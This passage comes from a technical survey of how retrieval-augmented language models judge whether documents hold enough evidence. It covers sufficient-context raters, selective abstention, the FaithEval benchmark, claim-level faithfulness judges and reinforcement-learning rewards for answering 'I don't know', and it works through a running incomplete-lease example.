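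- **Memory:** The model already knew the answer, or knew the missing part of it. One context listed the actresses in the film *Claudine's Return* but not the television role that the question asked about.
- **Inference:** The context left a small gap that the model could close. For example, a passage named the voice of Mickey Mouse and mentioned the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*, but didn't state that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.
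- **Guessing:** Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands had more members. Others were ambiguous, and the model happened to choose the intended meaning.
- **Complex reasoning:** One question asked how many cyclists had won three races in the same year. The model had to compare long lists of events and winners, and the rater considered this too much to infer.
- **Mistakes in grading:** The rater mislabelled the context, or the model that graded the answers accepted a wrong one.

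The cycling case looks more like a mistake by the rater, since the lists seem to contain the answer. Joren and colleagues believe that memory explains most of the correct answers. However, the models still gave many correct answers after the researchers removed questions the models could answer without documents, and the researchers don't report how many correct answers each explanation accounts for.

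On the insufficient contexts in the hand-labelled set, five models were correct only 8–23% of the time, abstained 50–73% of the time, and were wrong 15–40% of the time. This suggests that the 35–62% range should not be generalized. Joren and colleagues had chosen these questions to depend on the context, so memory helped less, and human labels removed the rater's mistakes. The lower range is probably a better guide for the tenant, whose notice period no model could have memorized.

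### Selective generation

The simplest way to use the rater is to abstain whenever it labels a context insufficient. This rule suits the document-only standard, which PFaithBench also applies by counting correct answers from memory as errors. But Joren and colleagues want the model to use its memory when it can, and they object that the rule would discard too many correct answers. The rule also doesn't prevent wrong answers when the context is sufficient.

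A gate of this kind can also let through cases where the documents lack the answer. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* reports putting RINSE in front of 12 open models, all instructed to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. On average, the models still answered 51.1% of insufficient cases, down from 63.6% without RINSE, and the share of sufficient cases they answered also fell, from 86.1% to 78.3%.

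Joren and colleagues instead combine the rater's label with the model's confidence:

1. The model answers the question from the context and rates its own confidence in the answer.
2. FLAMe labels the context 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if not.
3. A logistic regression turns the two numbers into an estimated probability that the answer is correct.
4. The system gives the answer if this probability is above a threshold θ, and otherwise abstains.

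The regression has the same form as a linear probe, but with only two inputs:

probability correct = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁ × confidence + w₂ × label))

Training on questions with known answers sets *b*, *w₁* and *w₂*. The language model doesn't change, so the method works with commercial models. An operator can adjust θ without retraining.

#### Asking a model how sure it is

For the open models, the confidence score is P(True). *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the probability that a model assigns to a particular answer being correct. The largest model in that paper, with 52 billion parameters, could often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, though models tended to overestimate the plausibility of their own answers. Joren and colleagues estimate P(True) by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the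 model five times whether an answer is correct.

This would be expensive with a commercial model, so for Gemini and GPT-4o, *Sufficient Context* uses one prompt that asks for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. The higher probability is the score, called P(Correct).

When a model is given retrieved text, its stated confidence is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, measured this mismatch with expected calibration error. The measure sorts answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a model claims 90% confidence in ten answers and gets five right, that group's gap is 0.4. Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had average errors of 0.41 to 0.58. Adding two unhelpful passages to one that contained the answer made the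 models more confident.

#### A small example

Suppose the tenant asks six questions about the incomplete lease, and the regression has learned *b* = −3, *w₁* = 4 and *w₂* = 2. All the numbers in this example are invented. For the question about rent, the sum is −3 + 4 × 0.98 + 2 = 2.92, which gives a probability of 0.95.

| Question | Confidence | Lease sufficient? | Estimated probability | Model's answer |
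|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.98 | Yes | 0.95 | Right |
| Boiler repairs | 0.95 | No | 0.69 | Right, from memory |
| Notice period | 0.90 | No | 0.65 | Wrong: "60 days" |
| Deposit | 0.85 | Yes | 0.92 | Right |
| Pets | 0.70 | Yes | 0.86 | Right |
| Parking | 0.60 | No | 0.35 | Wrong |

Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Lowering θ raises coverage. The table compares the combined score with a threshold on confidence alone.

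| Questions answered | Coverage | Accuracy, confidence alone | Accuracy, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| 4 | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 80% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 67% | 67% |

With θ = 0.67, the combined system answers four questions correctly and abstains on the notice period and parking. A system that uses confidence alone and also answers four questions gives "60 days" as one of its answers.

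The label lowers a question's score by a fixed amount but doesn't by itself block the answer. If the model were completely certain of "60 days", the estimated probability would be 0.73, and the system would give the false answer even though the rater had correctly labelled the lease insufficient. Using the label this way carries that risk, but it also lets the system give right answers such as the one about the boiler. An operator who wants only answers from the document should have the system decline to answer whenever the rater labels the document insufficient.

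#### Gains and a case without one

Adding the label to the confidence score improved selective accuracy by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT-4o and Gemma. On HotpotQA, Gemma gained more than 10% when it answered only the questions with the highest scores, and Gemini gained more than 5% when it answered about 70% of them.

For Gemma on MuSiQue, the regression gave the label a weight of zero, so the combined method was identical to using confidence alone. Joren and colleagues attribute this to Gemma's low overall accuracy on that dataset (18.4%). If a model is usually wrong even when the context is sufficient, the label doesn't help much in predicting whether its answer is right. FLAMe's chunks may also have contributed, because MuSiQue's questions need facts from several paragraphs, which could fall in different chunks.

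### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach Mistral 7B to abstain directly, because running a 24-billion-parameter rater beside such a small model takes a lot of compute. They made three versions of a 2,000-example training set. The first kept all the gold answers, the second replaced 400 randomly chosen answers with "I don't know", and the third did the same for 400 examples with insufficient context. They trained separate models for MuSiQue and HotpotQA.

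| Correct / abstained / wrong | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 28.8% / 11.8% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 9.2% / 44.2% |
| Gold answers only | 31.4% / 0% / 68.6% | 43.4% / 0% / 56.6% |
| 400 random replacements | 23.0% / 1.2% / 75.8% | 41.6% / 0.8% / 57.6% |
| 400 replacements with insufficient contexts | 23.0% / 2.2% / 74.8% | 41.2% / 2.0% / 56.8% |

The models trained with "I don't know" abstained less often than the untrained model and gave more wrong answers. This contradicts the paper's introduction, which describes fine-tuning as increasing abstention but reducing correct answers. That is true only in comparison with training on gold answers alone. In a later talk, the team called the experiment "Not a good solution".

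The training data probably explains much of the failure. The HotpotQA examples came from a set in which only 44% of contexts were sufficient, so around 1,120 of the 2,000 would have had insufficient contexts. Replacing 400 answers left about 720 examples that still taught the model to give an answer the document didn't support. Results also varied widely during training, and Joren and colleagues made matters worse by keeping the version with the most correct answers, a measure that gives no credit for abstaining.

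In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) used more consistent examples. They gave each question four contexts: one with little relevant evidence, one with part of the evidence, one with just enough, and one with extra material added. The model had to abstain on the first two and answer from the others.

Their method scores each context by *s* = log p(answer) − log p(abstain), which is positive when the model favours answering. The central part of the loss compares the score with partial evidence, s₁, with the score when there is just enough, s₂:

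L = max(0, s₁ + m) + max(0, m − s₂)

The loss is zero only when s₁ ≤ −m and s₂ ≥ m. With m = 1, a score of 0.5 on the incomplete lease would add 1.5 to the loss, and training would push the score down towards −1.

After training on 2,400 questions, Qwen2.5-3B abstained on 93.4% of insufficient contexts and favoured answering on 83.3% of those with just enough evidence. A rival method trained on the same contexts without this loss abstained on 92.5% and favoured answering on 93.0%. Most of the improvement over the earlier experiment therefore seems to come from showing the model the same question with and without enough evidence, and labelling every insufficient context for abstention.

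### Asking what is missing

A rater that outputs only "insufficient" gives the tenant no explanation, and it may have reached the right label for a bad reason. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, ask a model to name the missing information first. Their method, Identify-then-Verify, works as follows:

1. Llama-3.1-8B reads the question and context and describes what is missing. It does this five times, with some randomness, because single attempts often disagree.
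2. Another model turns each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system keeps the description that is most similar to the others on average.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the supposedly missing information is in the context after all. If it is, the system labels the context sufficient, and otherwise insufficient.

For the incomplete lease, most descriptions should be some version of "the notice period is not stated". GPT-4o would search the lease for a notice period, find none and confirm that it is missing.

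The check matters because models can claim that information is missing when it isn't. One passage stated that Metallica's earnings rose to $43.1 million because of their 2004 tour, and the question asked how much the band earned from the tour. In one attempt the model called the passage sufficient, and in another it objected that some of the money might have come from elsewhere. The first answer matches the dataset, though the objection seems fair. On most datasets, the check corrected some of the errors left by the first two steps, up to 37% of them.

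Jain and Garimella compared their method with Joren and colleagues' prompt, run on GPT-4o, and with MIGRES. MIGRES prompts a model to answer or reply "unanswerable", and any answer counts as a sign that the context is sufficient. Jain and Garimella removed questions that GPT-4o could answer without context. The BBC, Yelp and Reddit questions come from CouldAsk, a benchmark of questions whose assumptions may conflict with the text.

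| Accuracy | Sufficient-context prompt | MIGRES | Identify-then-Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| MuSiQue, full version | 59.5% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| BBC | 63.9% | 66.9% | 78.8% |
| Yelp | 61.8% | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Reddit | 59.5% | 58.2% | 69.7% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 82.9% | 82.1% | 69.5% |
| FaithEval, unanswerable questions | 78.1% | 69.0% | 57.6% |

The new method did best where a question needed several steps or an inference, but clearly worst on SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval. Jain and Garimella attribute this to their instructions for the final check, which allowed reasonable inferences. One FaithEval question asks what teachers are at high risk for. Someone had removed the sentence about burnout from the passage, so abstaining is the correct response under the benchmark. But the passage still listed occupational stress as a hazard, and the checker accepted that. Its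 verdict is defensible because the label depends on how literally one reads the question.

When Jain and Garimella told the checker to require an explicit statement, accuracy rose to 84.1% on SQuAD 2.0 and 90.2% on FaithEval. The FaithEval result is hard to interpret because every question in that part of the benchmark is unanswerable, so a checker that always replied "insufficient" would score 100%. They don't report how the stricter instruction affected the datasets where the lenient one had done well.

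The method also checks only one gap. If the tenant asks for the notice period and how to deliver the notice, the gap identified from the five descriptions might be the delivery method. If the system then found that in the lease, it would call the context sufficient even though the notice period was still missing. Each decision also takes six calls to language models, compared with one for a simple rater.

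A system that identifies what information is missing can search for it before declining to answer. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trains a judge to return a verdict and a list of missing items, which guides the next search. The judge's instructions require the verdict "insufficient" if the documents lack the answer, even when the judge could give it without them.

*Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a similar step in a commercial Google product. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing about allergies, so a "Sufficient Context Agent" identifies the gap and triggers another search for terms such as "rashes". The system correctly answered 90.1% of 824 questions, many of which need several documents, even when it first had to choose among four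 document collections.

In the tenant's case, such a system might find the missing page in another file. If the page doesn't exist, the system has to stop searching and abstain. The published results measure only correct answers, not how reliably the system stops and abstains.

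## FaithEval and claim checking: scoring faithfulness

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the software company Salesforce, tests how reliably models abstain by removing the answers from passages and counting how often models reply "unknown". Other researchers split a reply into claims and check each one against the document, and each method catches failures that the other misses.

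### Removing the answer from a passage

The version in Salesforce's *FaithEval Benchmark* collection has about 2,490 unanswerable items. They come from ten older datasets, including SQuAD, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Ming and colleagues made each item as follows:

1. GPT-4o received a passage, a question and the answer. It went through the passage sentence by sentence and removed every sentence that mentioned the answer.
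2. It added a replacement sentence only where the text would otherwise be incoherent, and explained why the passage no longer supported the answer.
3. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, checked the result.
4. Three crowdworkers judged each item, and the researchers kept it if a majority found it valid. The workers agreed more than 98% of the time.

The edited passage keeps most of the original text, so it is still relevant to the question. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and who took transit in 2015, but the question asks which group was larger in 2009. A model that answers "carpooling" makes the same kind of mistake as one that gives the tenant "60 days".

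The editing instructions cover sentences that mention the answer, so a sentence that implies the answer without naming it can remain. This may explain the disputed item about teachers that Jain and Garimella discussed.

Machine-edited passages may also be easier than real ones. *CUB* (2025) tested seven methods for improving how models use context, and many looked better on simple synthetic data than on naturally occurring examples.

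### Scoring "unknown"

Under the prompt, the model must give the exact answer using only the context, or reply "unknown" if the context has no information. Strict scoring counts a reply as correct if it contains the word "unknown". It rejects "The lease does not give a notice period" but accepts "The notice period is unknown, but it is usually 30 days", even though the second reply includes a guess.

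A looser version also accepts "no answer", "no information", "unclear" and "not". The example code on Salesforce AI Research's *FaithEval* page matches these strings anywhere in the reply, even inside longer words. It would count "The notice period is 30 days" as an abstention because "notice" contains "not".

The choice of scoring hardly affects the best models. Under looser scoring, GPT-4o's score rises from 59.7% to 59.9%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 62.1% to 63.0%. But Mistral-7B rises from 29.0% to 39.5%, and Microsoft's Phi-3-medium from 7.4% to 25.3%. Some of these extra matches must be real abstentions worded differently, but the totals don't show how many are accidental.

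### How the models of 2024 did

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models. The table gives strict scores for six of them, overall and on two of the ten source datasets.

| Model | All unanswerable items | HotpotQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 71.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 81.2% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 62.8% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 62.8% | 9.6% |
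| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 28.8% | 8.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 17.6% | 2.4% |

Models that answered accurately from the original passages did not always abstain when the answer was missing. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly from the original passages, close to the best model's 80.1%, but almost never replied "unknown" after the answer was removed.

No model scored above 24.4% on SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show clues with search results. Ming and colleagues don't explain why. A model may recognize the answer from the clue alone, or the remaining search results may still contain enough evidence to work it out, in which case some of the labels would be wrong.

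Asking models to explain their reasoning raised the best score to 71.8%. However, models were instructed to give a brief answer before their reasoning, so the written reasoning could not have shaped that answer. A longer reply is also more likely to include the word "unknown", which could account for some of the gain.

The larger weakness is that every question in this part is unanswerable, so the score doesn't measure how often a model abstains when the document contains the answer. Measuring that requires answerable questions with the same instruction, as in PFaithBench's paired evaluation.

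Ming and colleagues checked whether an added instruction lowers accuracy on ordinary passages only for another part of FaithEval, in which two documents contradict each other. In one example, one document calls the tiger in *Life of Pi* Richard Parker and the other calls him William Shakespeare. The correct reply to such contradictions is "conflict", which Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 94.4% of the time and GPT-4o 93.2%. When the researchers added the "conflict" instruction to questions with ordinary passages, Claude's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% and GPT-4o's from 85% to 83%. An instruction to reply "unknown" could lower accuracy similarly.

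The remaining part has about 1,000 science questions, each with a passage that supports a false answer, such as that a branch floats because wood is magnetic. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage. When given the passage, it gave the false answer only 47.5% of the time, and its other replies count as failures under the document-only standard.

### Checking a reply claim by claim

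FaithEval's method works for one-word replies. For longer ones, a claim checker splits the reply into separate statements and asks a judge model whether the document supports each of them. The simplest score is the share of claims that pass:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

If a system tells the tenant, "The landlord must return your deposit within 60 days, and the notice period is 30 days", the first claim passes and the second fails, so the reply scores 1/2. Under a stricter rule, the whole reply fails if any claim does.

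Developers also use such scores in training. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for legal and other professional work that is rewarded for claims its cited sources support. The reward averages a weight for each claim, and claims that follow from their sources get the highest weight. During one stage of training the smaller model, the share of these claims rose from 47% to 65%, while the share without any citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The share that contradicted their sources barely changed. Attaching a citation is easier to learn than finding the right one, and the share of claims with irrelevant citations fell only from 19% to 14%.

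#### HalluGuard

HalluGuard is a 4-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. It classifies one claim at a time as grounded or hallucinated and gives a justification that refers to the document.

To train it, Bergeron and colleagues filtered 250,000 web pages down to 86,024 and had a larger model rewrite them in 18 styles. That model then wrote one claim for each document. Half of the claims were grounded, a quarter contradicted the document, and a quarter added information the document did not contain. After other models checked the labels and justifications, 75,360 training examples remained.

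The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of grounded and hallucinated claims that a judge labels correctly. Guessing scores 50%. RAGTruth, one of the 11 test datasets, contains hallucinations from retrieval-augmented systems.

| Judge | RAGTruth | Average of all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 83.7% | 73.8% |
| HalluGuard, based on Qwen3-4B | 84.0% | 75.7% |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 84.0% | 77.4% |
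| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.9% | 77.6% |

HalluGuard nearly matches GPT-4o, but on RAGTruth the untrained model did too. On claims from ExpertQA, HalluGuard scored 60.0%, and none of the 18 models compared exceeded 60.9%.

A judge with 84% accuracy can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, 100 of them hallucinated, and the judge is right 84% of the time on both hallucinated and grounded claims. The judge catches 84 hallucinations but also flags 144 grounded claims, so most of its warnings are wrong.

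Different judges can also give different results for the same system. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five automatic measures of factual accuracy on 11 datasets. The measures were inconsistent with each other and often misestimated a system's accuracy.

HalluGuard writes out its reasoning before each verdict by default. According to *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), reasoning improves the accuracy of hallucination detection overall but can reduce the share of hallucinations caught at critical detector settings.

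The two studies also give their judges different information. HalluGuard receives a document and a claim but not the user's question, while a judge prompt in *Reasoning's Razor* includes the question and an instruction to interpret the answer in light of it. This matters for short replies such as "60 days", which is not a complete claim until someone adds what it refers to. If a lease mentions 60 days but not as the notice period, the judge should reject the expanded claim "The notice period is 60 days", but "The lease mentions 60 days" would pass.

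### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding applies claim checking to long replies. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, had people write 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens, such as summarizing a medical study or explaining a court's conclusion. Half the requests are private, which makes it harder to train a model on the test.

Three models judge each reply. The prompt that worked best for two of them asks for one of four labels for every sentence:

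- supported by the document, with an excerpt that fully supports it;
- unsupported;
- contradicted by the document;
- needing no support, such as a greeting, an opinion or a disclaimer.

One unsupported factual claim is enough to fail the reply. The final score averages the judges' pass rates.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the requests but replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. The table shows how often each judge disagreed with human labels. The last two rows are calculated from the published precision and recall on a different test set.

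| Judge | Ungrounded replies passed | Grounded replies failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 56% | 5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% |
| GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |

All five judges passed about a third or more of the ungrounded replies. If the rates for the two newer judges held for every model, a model with only grounded replies would score about 78%, and one with only ungrounded replies about 42%. The real rates must vary between models, because OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%, though the benchmark's rule against evasive replies may also have lowered its score.

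Averaging several judges' scores also addresses favouritism. In the first version, models rated their own replies about 3 points higher on average than other models' replies.

#### Replies that avoid the question

A model could pass every claim check by saying very little. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell and is told only that the company "faced challenges". To prevent this, judges also check whether a reply adequately addresses the request, and a reply that fails counts as inaccurate. In the first version, a reply failed only if all three judges rejected it, and the check lowered models' scores by 1–5%.

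These judges were weak, labelling only 67–70% of 450 replies correctly. The published error rates imply that two thirds of the replies had the same label, so always choosing that label would have been right 67% of the time.

The prompts chosen for this check contained the user's request but not the document. This may do little harm for the benchmark's own requests, because the documents contain enough information to answer them all. It would be a serious problem for the incomplete lease, because a judge that cannot see the lease cannot tell whether "The lease does not give a notice period" is accurate or an excuse, and could count a correct abstention as a failure.

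### Both methods on the incomplete lease

The table shows how the two approaches would treat possible replies to the tenant, assuming the claim checker makes no mistakes and has no separate rule against evasive replies.

| Reply | FaithEval, strict | FaithEval, looser code | Claim checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unknown" | Pass | Pass | No claim to check |
| "The lease does not give a notice period" | Fail | Pass | Depends on the judge |
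| "The notice period is 30 days" | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| "The notice period is unknown, but it is usually 30 days" | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "The landlord must return the deposit within 60 days" | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The last reply is fully supported by the lease but doesn't answer the question. A claim checker needs a separate relevance test to reject it.

The abstention "Unknown" contains no claim, so its share of supported claims is 0/0. If the developers count this as a pass, a system that always answers "Unknown" gets a perfect score. The longer abstention claims that something is absent from the whole lease, which no single excerpt can prove. A judge that requires a supporting excerpt might reject it, while one that treats it as a disclaimer would accept it.

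Neither method handles partly answerable questions well, such as how to end a lease that requires written notice but doesn't state the notice period. FaithEval has no category for these questions because its only correct reply is "unknown". A claim checker would accept an answer that gives only the written-notice rule, so a system could avoid saying that the period is missing without losing points, as it could under Trust-Score.

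### Scores for newer models

On the second version of FACTS Grounding, published in December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0% and Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1%. Newer models did not always do better than older ones. GPT-5.1, for example, scored 50.0%, below GPT-5. Companies have since released stronger models.

The leaderboard has no documents that lack the answer, so it does not measure whether models abstain when given one. FACTS Search, another part of the leaderboard, records how often models decline to answer after searching the web. Gemini 3 Pro declined 4.4% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 16.9%. But Cheng and colleagues chose only questions with a known answer, so declining always counts against a model's accuracy, even when its searches found nothing useful.

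FaithEval results for 2026 models are also incomplete. Chen and colleagues report a score of 99.3% for Qwen3.5-397B on the part with contradictory documents. They also tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which scored 71.4% and 68.3% on factuality overall. Those averages include questions that models answer from memory, so they don't show how often the two models abstained on FaithEval's unanswerable items.

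Smaller models still do poorly on those items. With ordinary sampling, the six smaller models that Lee, Park and Lim tested abstained on fewer than half of the items on average.

The SQuAD 2.0 results from Sekharan and colleagues are more direct evidence about larger models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only about a tenth of the questions labelled unanswerable. The two models might not do as well on FaithEval, whose passages are often longer and whose questions come from more varied sources.

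High scores on FaithEval will become harder to interpret. *HalluLens* warns that fixed public tests can end up in training data, and the FaithEval items have been online since October 2024. A model trained on them could learn to reply "unknown" to particular questions without using the passage.

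## Reinforcement learning that rewards abstention

Developers can use a benchmark's scoring rule as the reward in reinforcement learning. The points it gives for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions then affect how often the model guesses.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* − (1 − *p*)λ on average. That beats abstaining only if

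p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of λ = 1 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 9 that threshold rises to 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so even if there is only a 5% chance that the tenant's notice period is 30 days, answering "30 days" has a higher expected reward than abstaining.

Adding λ to all three scores and dividing by 1 + λ gives an equivalent rule without negative numbers. A right answer still earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns λ / (1 + λ), which equals the threshold.

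The calculation changes if abstaining earns a full point when the document lacks the answer. Let *u* be the probability that it does. Abstaining then earns *u* on average, and the model should answer only if

p > (λ + u) / (1 + λ)

With no penalty, this reduces to the rule for SQuAD 2.0, under which the model should abstain whenever *u* is greater than *p*.

### How ordinary tests encourage guessing

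Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most tests leave the threshold at zero. They begin with pretraining, when a model first learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors.

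Later training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer, but the usual tests give developers little reason to do this. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave at most partial credit. On such tests, a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question's instructions, along with a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the same threshold rule with λ written in terms of *t*. A target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3, although the paper prints 2. They want existing benchmarks to adopt the rule, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little influence while all the other benchmarks reward guessing.

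Adding search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, since a model that finds nothing useful still loses no points by doing so. But the argument doesn't apply to tests such as SQuAD 2.0 and FaithEval, which count abstention as the right response when the document lacks the answer. The argument is also about what a score-maximizing model should do, and doesn't measure how much of real models' guessing comes from tests that don't penalize it.

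### Reasoning training and abstention

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *AbstentionBench* that training for correct answers reduces abstention. They tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. SQuAD 2.0, QASPER and MuSiQue supply documents, but many of the other datasets don't, and their questions involve unsolved problems, false premises or recent events. The overall results therefore don't separate how well models read a document from how well they recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

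Two models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. Tülu 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy from each training stage, provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning. These models abstained less after the reinforcement learning stage, which rewarded them for answering mathematics problems correctly and following checkable instructions.

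Letting one reasoning model think for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention rate on mathematics problems with missing information stayed the same or fell. The F1 score for abstention, which also penalizes unnecessary abstentions, fell too, so the drop in abstention did not simply correct earlier over-abstention.

The models often expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also reports that reasoning models have internal information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This agrees with the earlier probing experiments, in which hidden states contained information about answerability that the answers did not reflect.

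Sim and colleagues found the opposite when models answered from retrieved documents, with reasoning versions usually better at recognizing unanswerable questions. Their prompt told the models when to refuse, whereas AbstentionBench's main test had no such instruction. When Kirichenko and colleagues added one, both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more, without many more unjustified abstentions. Training for correctness may therefore affect a model's default behavior more than its ability to abstain when told to.

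### Group relative policy optimization

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024. It works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, with some randomness.
2. A program gives each answer a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
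4. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in answers with a negative advantage less likely. A limit called clipping keeps any one update small.
5. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

Suppose a model writes six replies to a question, of which two are right, three are wrong and one is an abstention. If right answers earn 1 and both wrong answers and abstentions earn 0, the average reward is 0.33. The abstention is below average, so training makes it less likely. If wrong answers earn −1 instead, the average is −0.17, and training makes the abstention more likely because its reward of 0 is now above average.

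In general, training favours abstention when the share of right answers among the attempts is below λ / (1 + λ). The share here is 40%, which is above the 0% threshold for λ = 0 but below the 50% threshold for λ = 1. GRPO therefore applies the threshold to the model's actual success rate and doesn't need a confidence estimate from the model.

When all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If a model always replies "30 days" or "60 days" to the tenant, it never produces the abstention that training is meant to reward. Developers therefore often fine-tune the model on some examples first, a step they call a cold start.

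Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the effect of the reward's size when a group contains only two outcomes. If three of four replies are wrong and earn 0, and the fourth is an abstention, the abstention's advantage is 1.73 whether it earns 1 point or 0.05.

### Training with documents that lack the answer

In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) applied GRPO to questions with supplied documents. They trained on MuSiQue and also tested on HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another dataset of questions that need several facts. To make unanswerable versions of the latter two, they removed one document containing necessary evidence. They then kept only the questions that Qwen2.5-7B failed to answer in every one of 32 attempts, which excludes those it could easily answer from memory.

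The reward depends on how the model performed before training. Let *x₀* be the share of its responses that were correct, including justified abstentions, and *y₀* the share that were hallucinated.

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Right answer or justified abstention | +y₀ |
| Over-abstention | 0 |
| Hallucinated answer | −x₀ |

The penalty relative to the reward is λ = *x₀* / *y₀*, where *x₀* and *y₀* are the model's rates of correct answers and hallucinations before training. Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 54.1% of MuSiQue questions correctly and hallucinated on 32.8%, so its λ would be about 1.6. Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated less, so its λ would be about 3.6. A model that hallucinates less before training therefore gets a larger relative penalty for each hallucination.

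FaithRL also checks whether the evidence supports each reasoning step. Suppose a model reads the complete lease and gives the right notice period, but one of its steps misreads the deposit clause. Training rewards every step except that one. If the final answer is wrong, training penalizes only the unsupported steps.

The next table averages the results over the three datasets. TruthRL is an earlier method that gives +1 for a correct response, 0 for over-abstention and −1 for a hallucination. Over-abstention is 100% minus the published rates of correct and hallucinated responses. It is a share of all questions, so the rate among answerable questions must be higher.

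| Model and training | Correct | Hallucinated | Over-abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 62.3% | 30.4% | 7.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GRPO with right/wrong reward | 80.7% | 16.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthRL | 81.2% | 13.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, FaithRL | 84.3% | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 67.8% | 16.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO with right/wrong reward | 82.8% | 14.4% | 2.8% |
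| Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL | 82.2% | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, FaithRL | 82.4% | 7.3% | 10.3% |

The simple right/wrong reward nearly halved Llama's hallucinations, even though it didn't penalize wrong answers. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues, because "I don't know" was the right answer to the unanswerable questions and earned full credit.

Gui and colleagues claim that FaithRL does more than trade usefulness for honesty. The Llama results support this, since the model gave more correct responses and fewer hallucinations than with plain GRPO, although over-abstention rose by 2.7 points. The Qwen results don't support it, because hallucinations fell by 7.1 points but over-abstention rose by 7.5 and correct responses barely changed.

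Another method published the same month is also called FaithRL. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses it to reward small models for reasoning steps that the document supports. All of the documents it uses contain the answer, and the reward gives no credit for abstaining, so the results don't show whether the method helps when the answer is missing.

#### Rewarding the judgement of sufficiency

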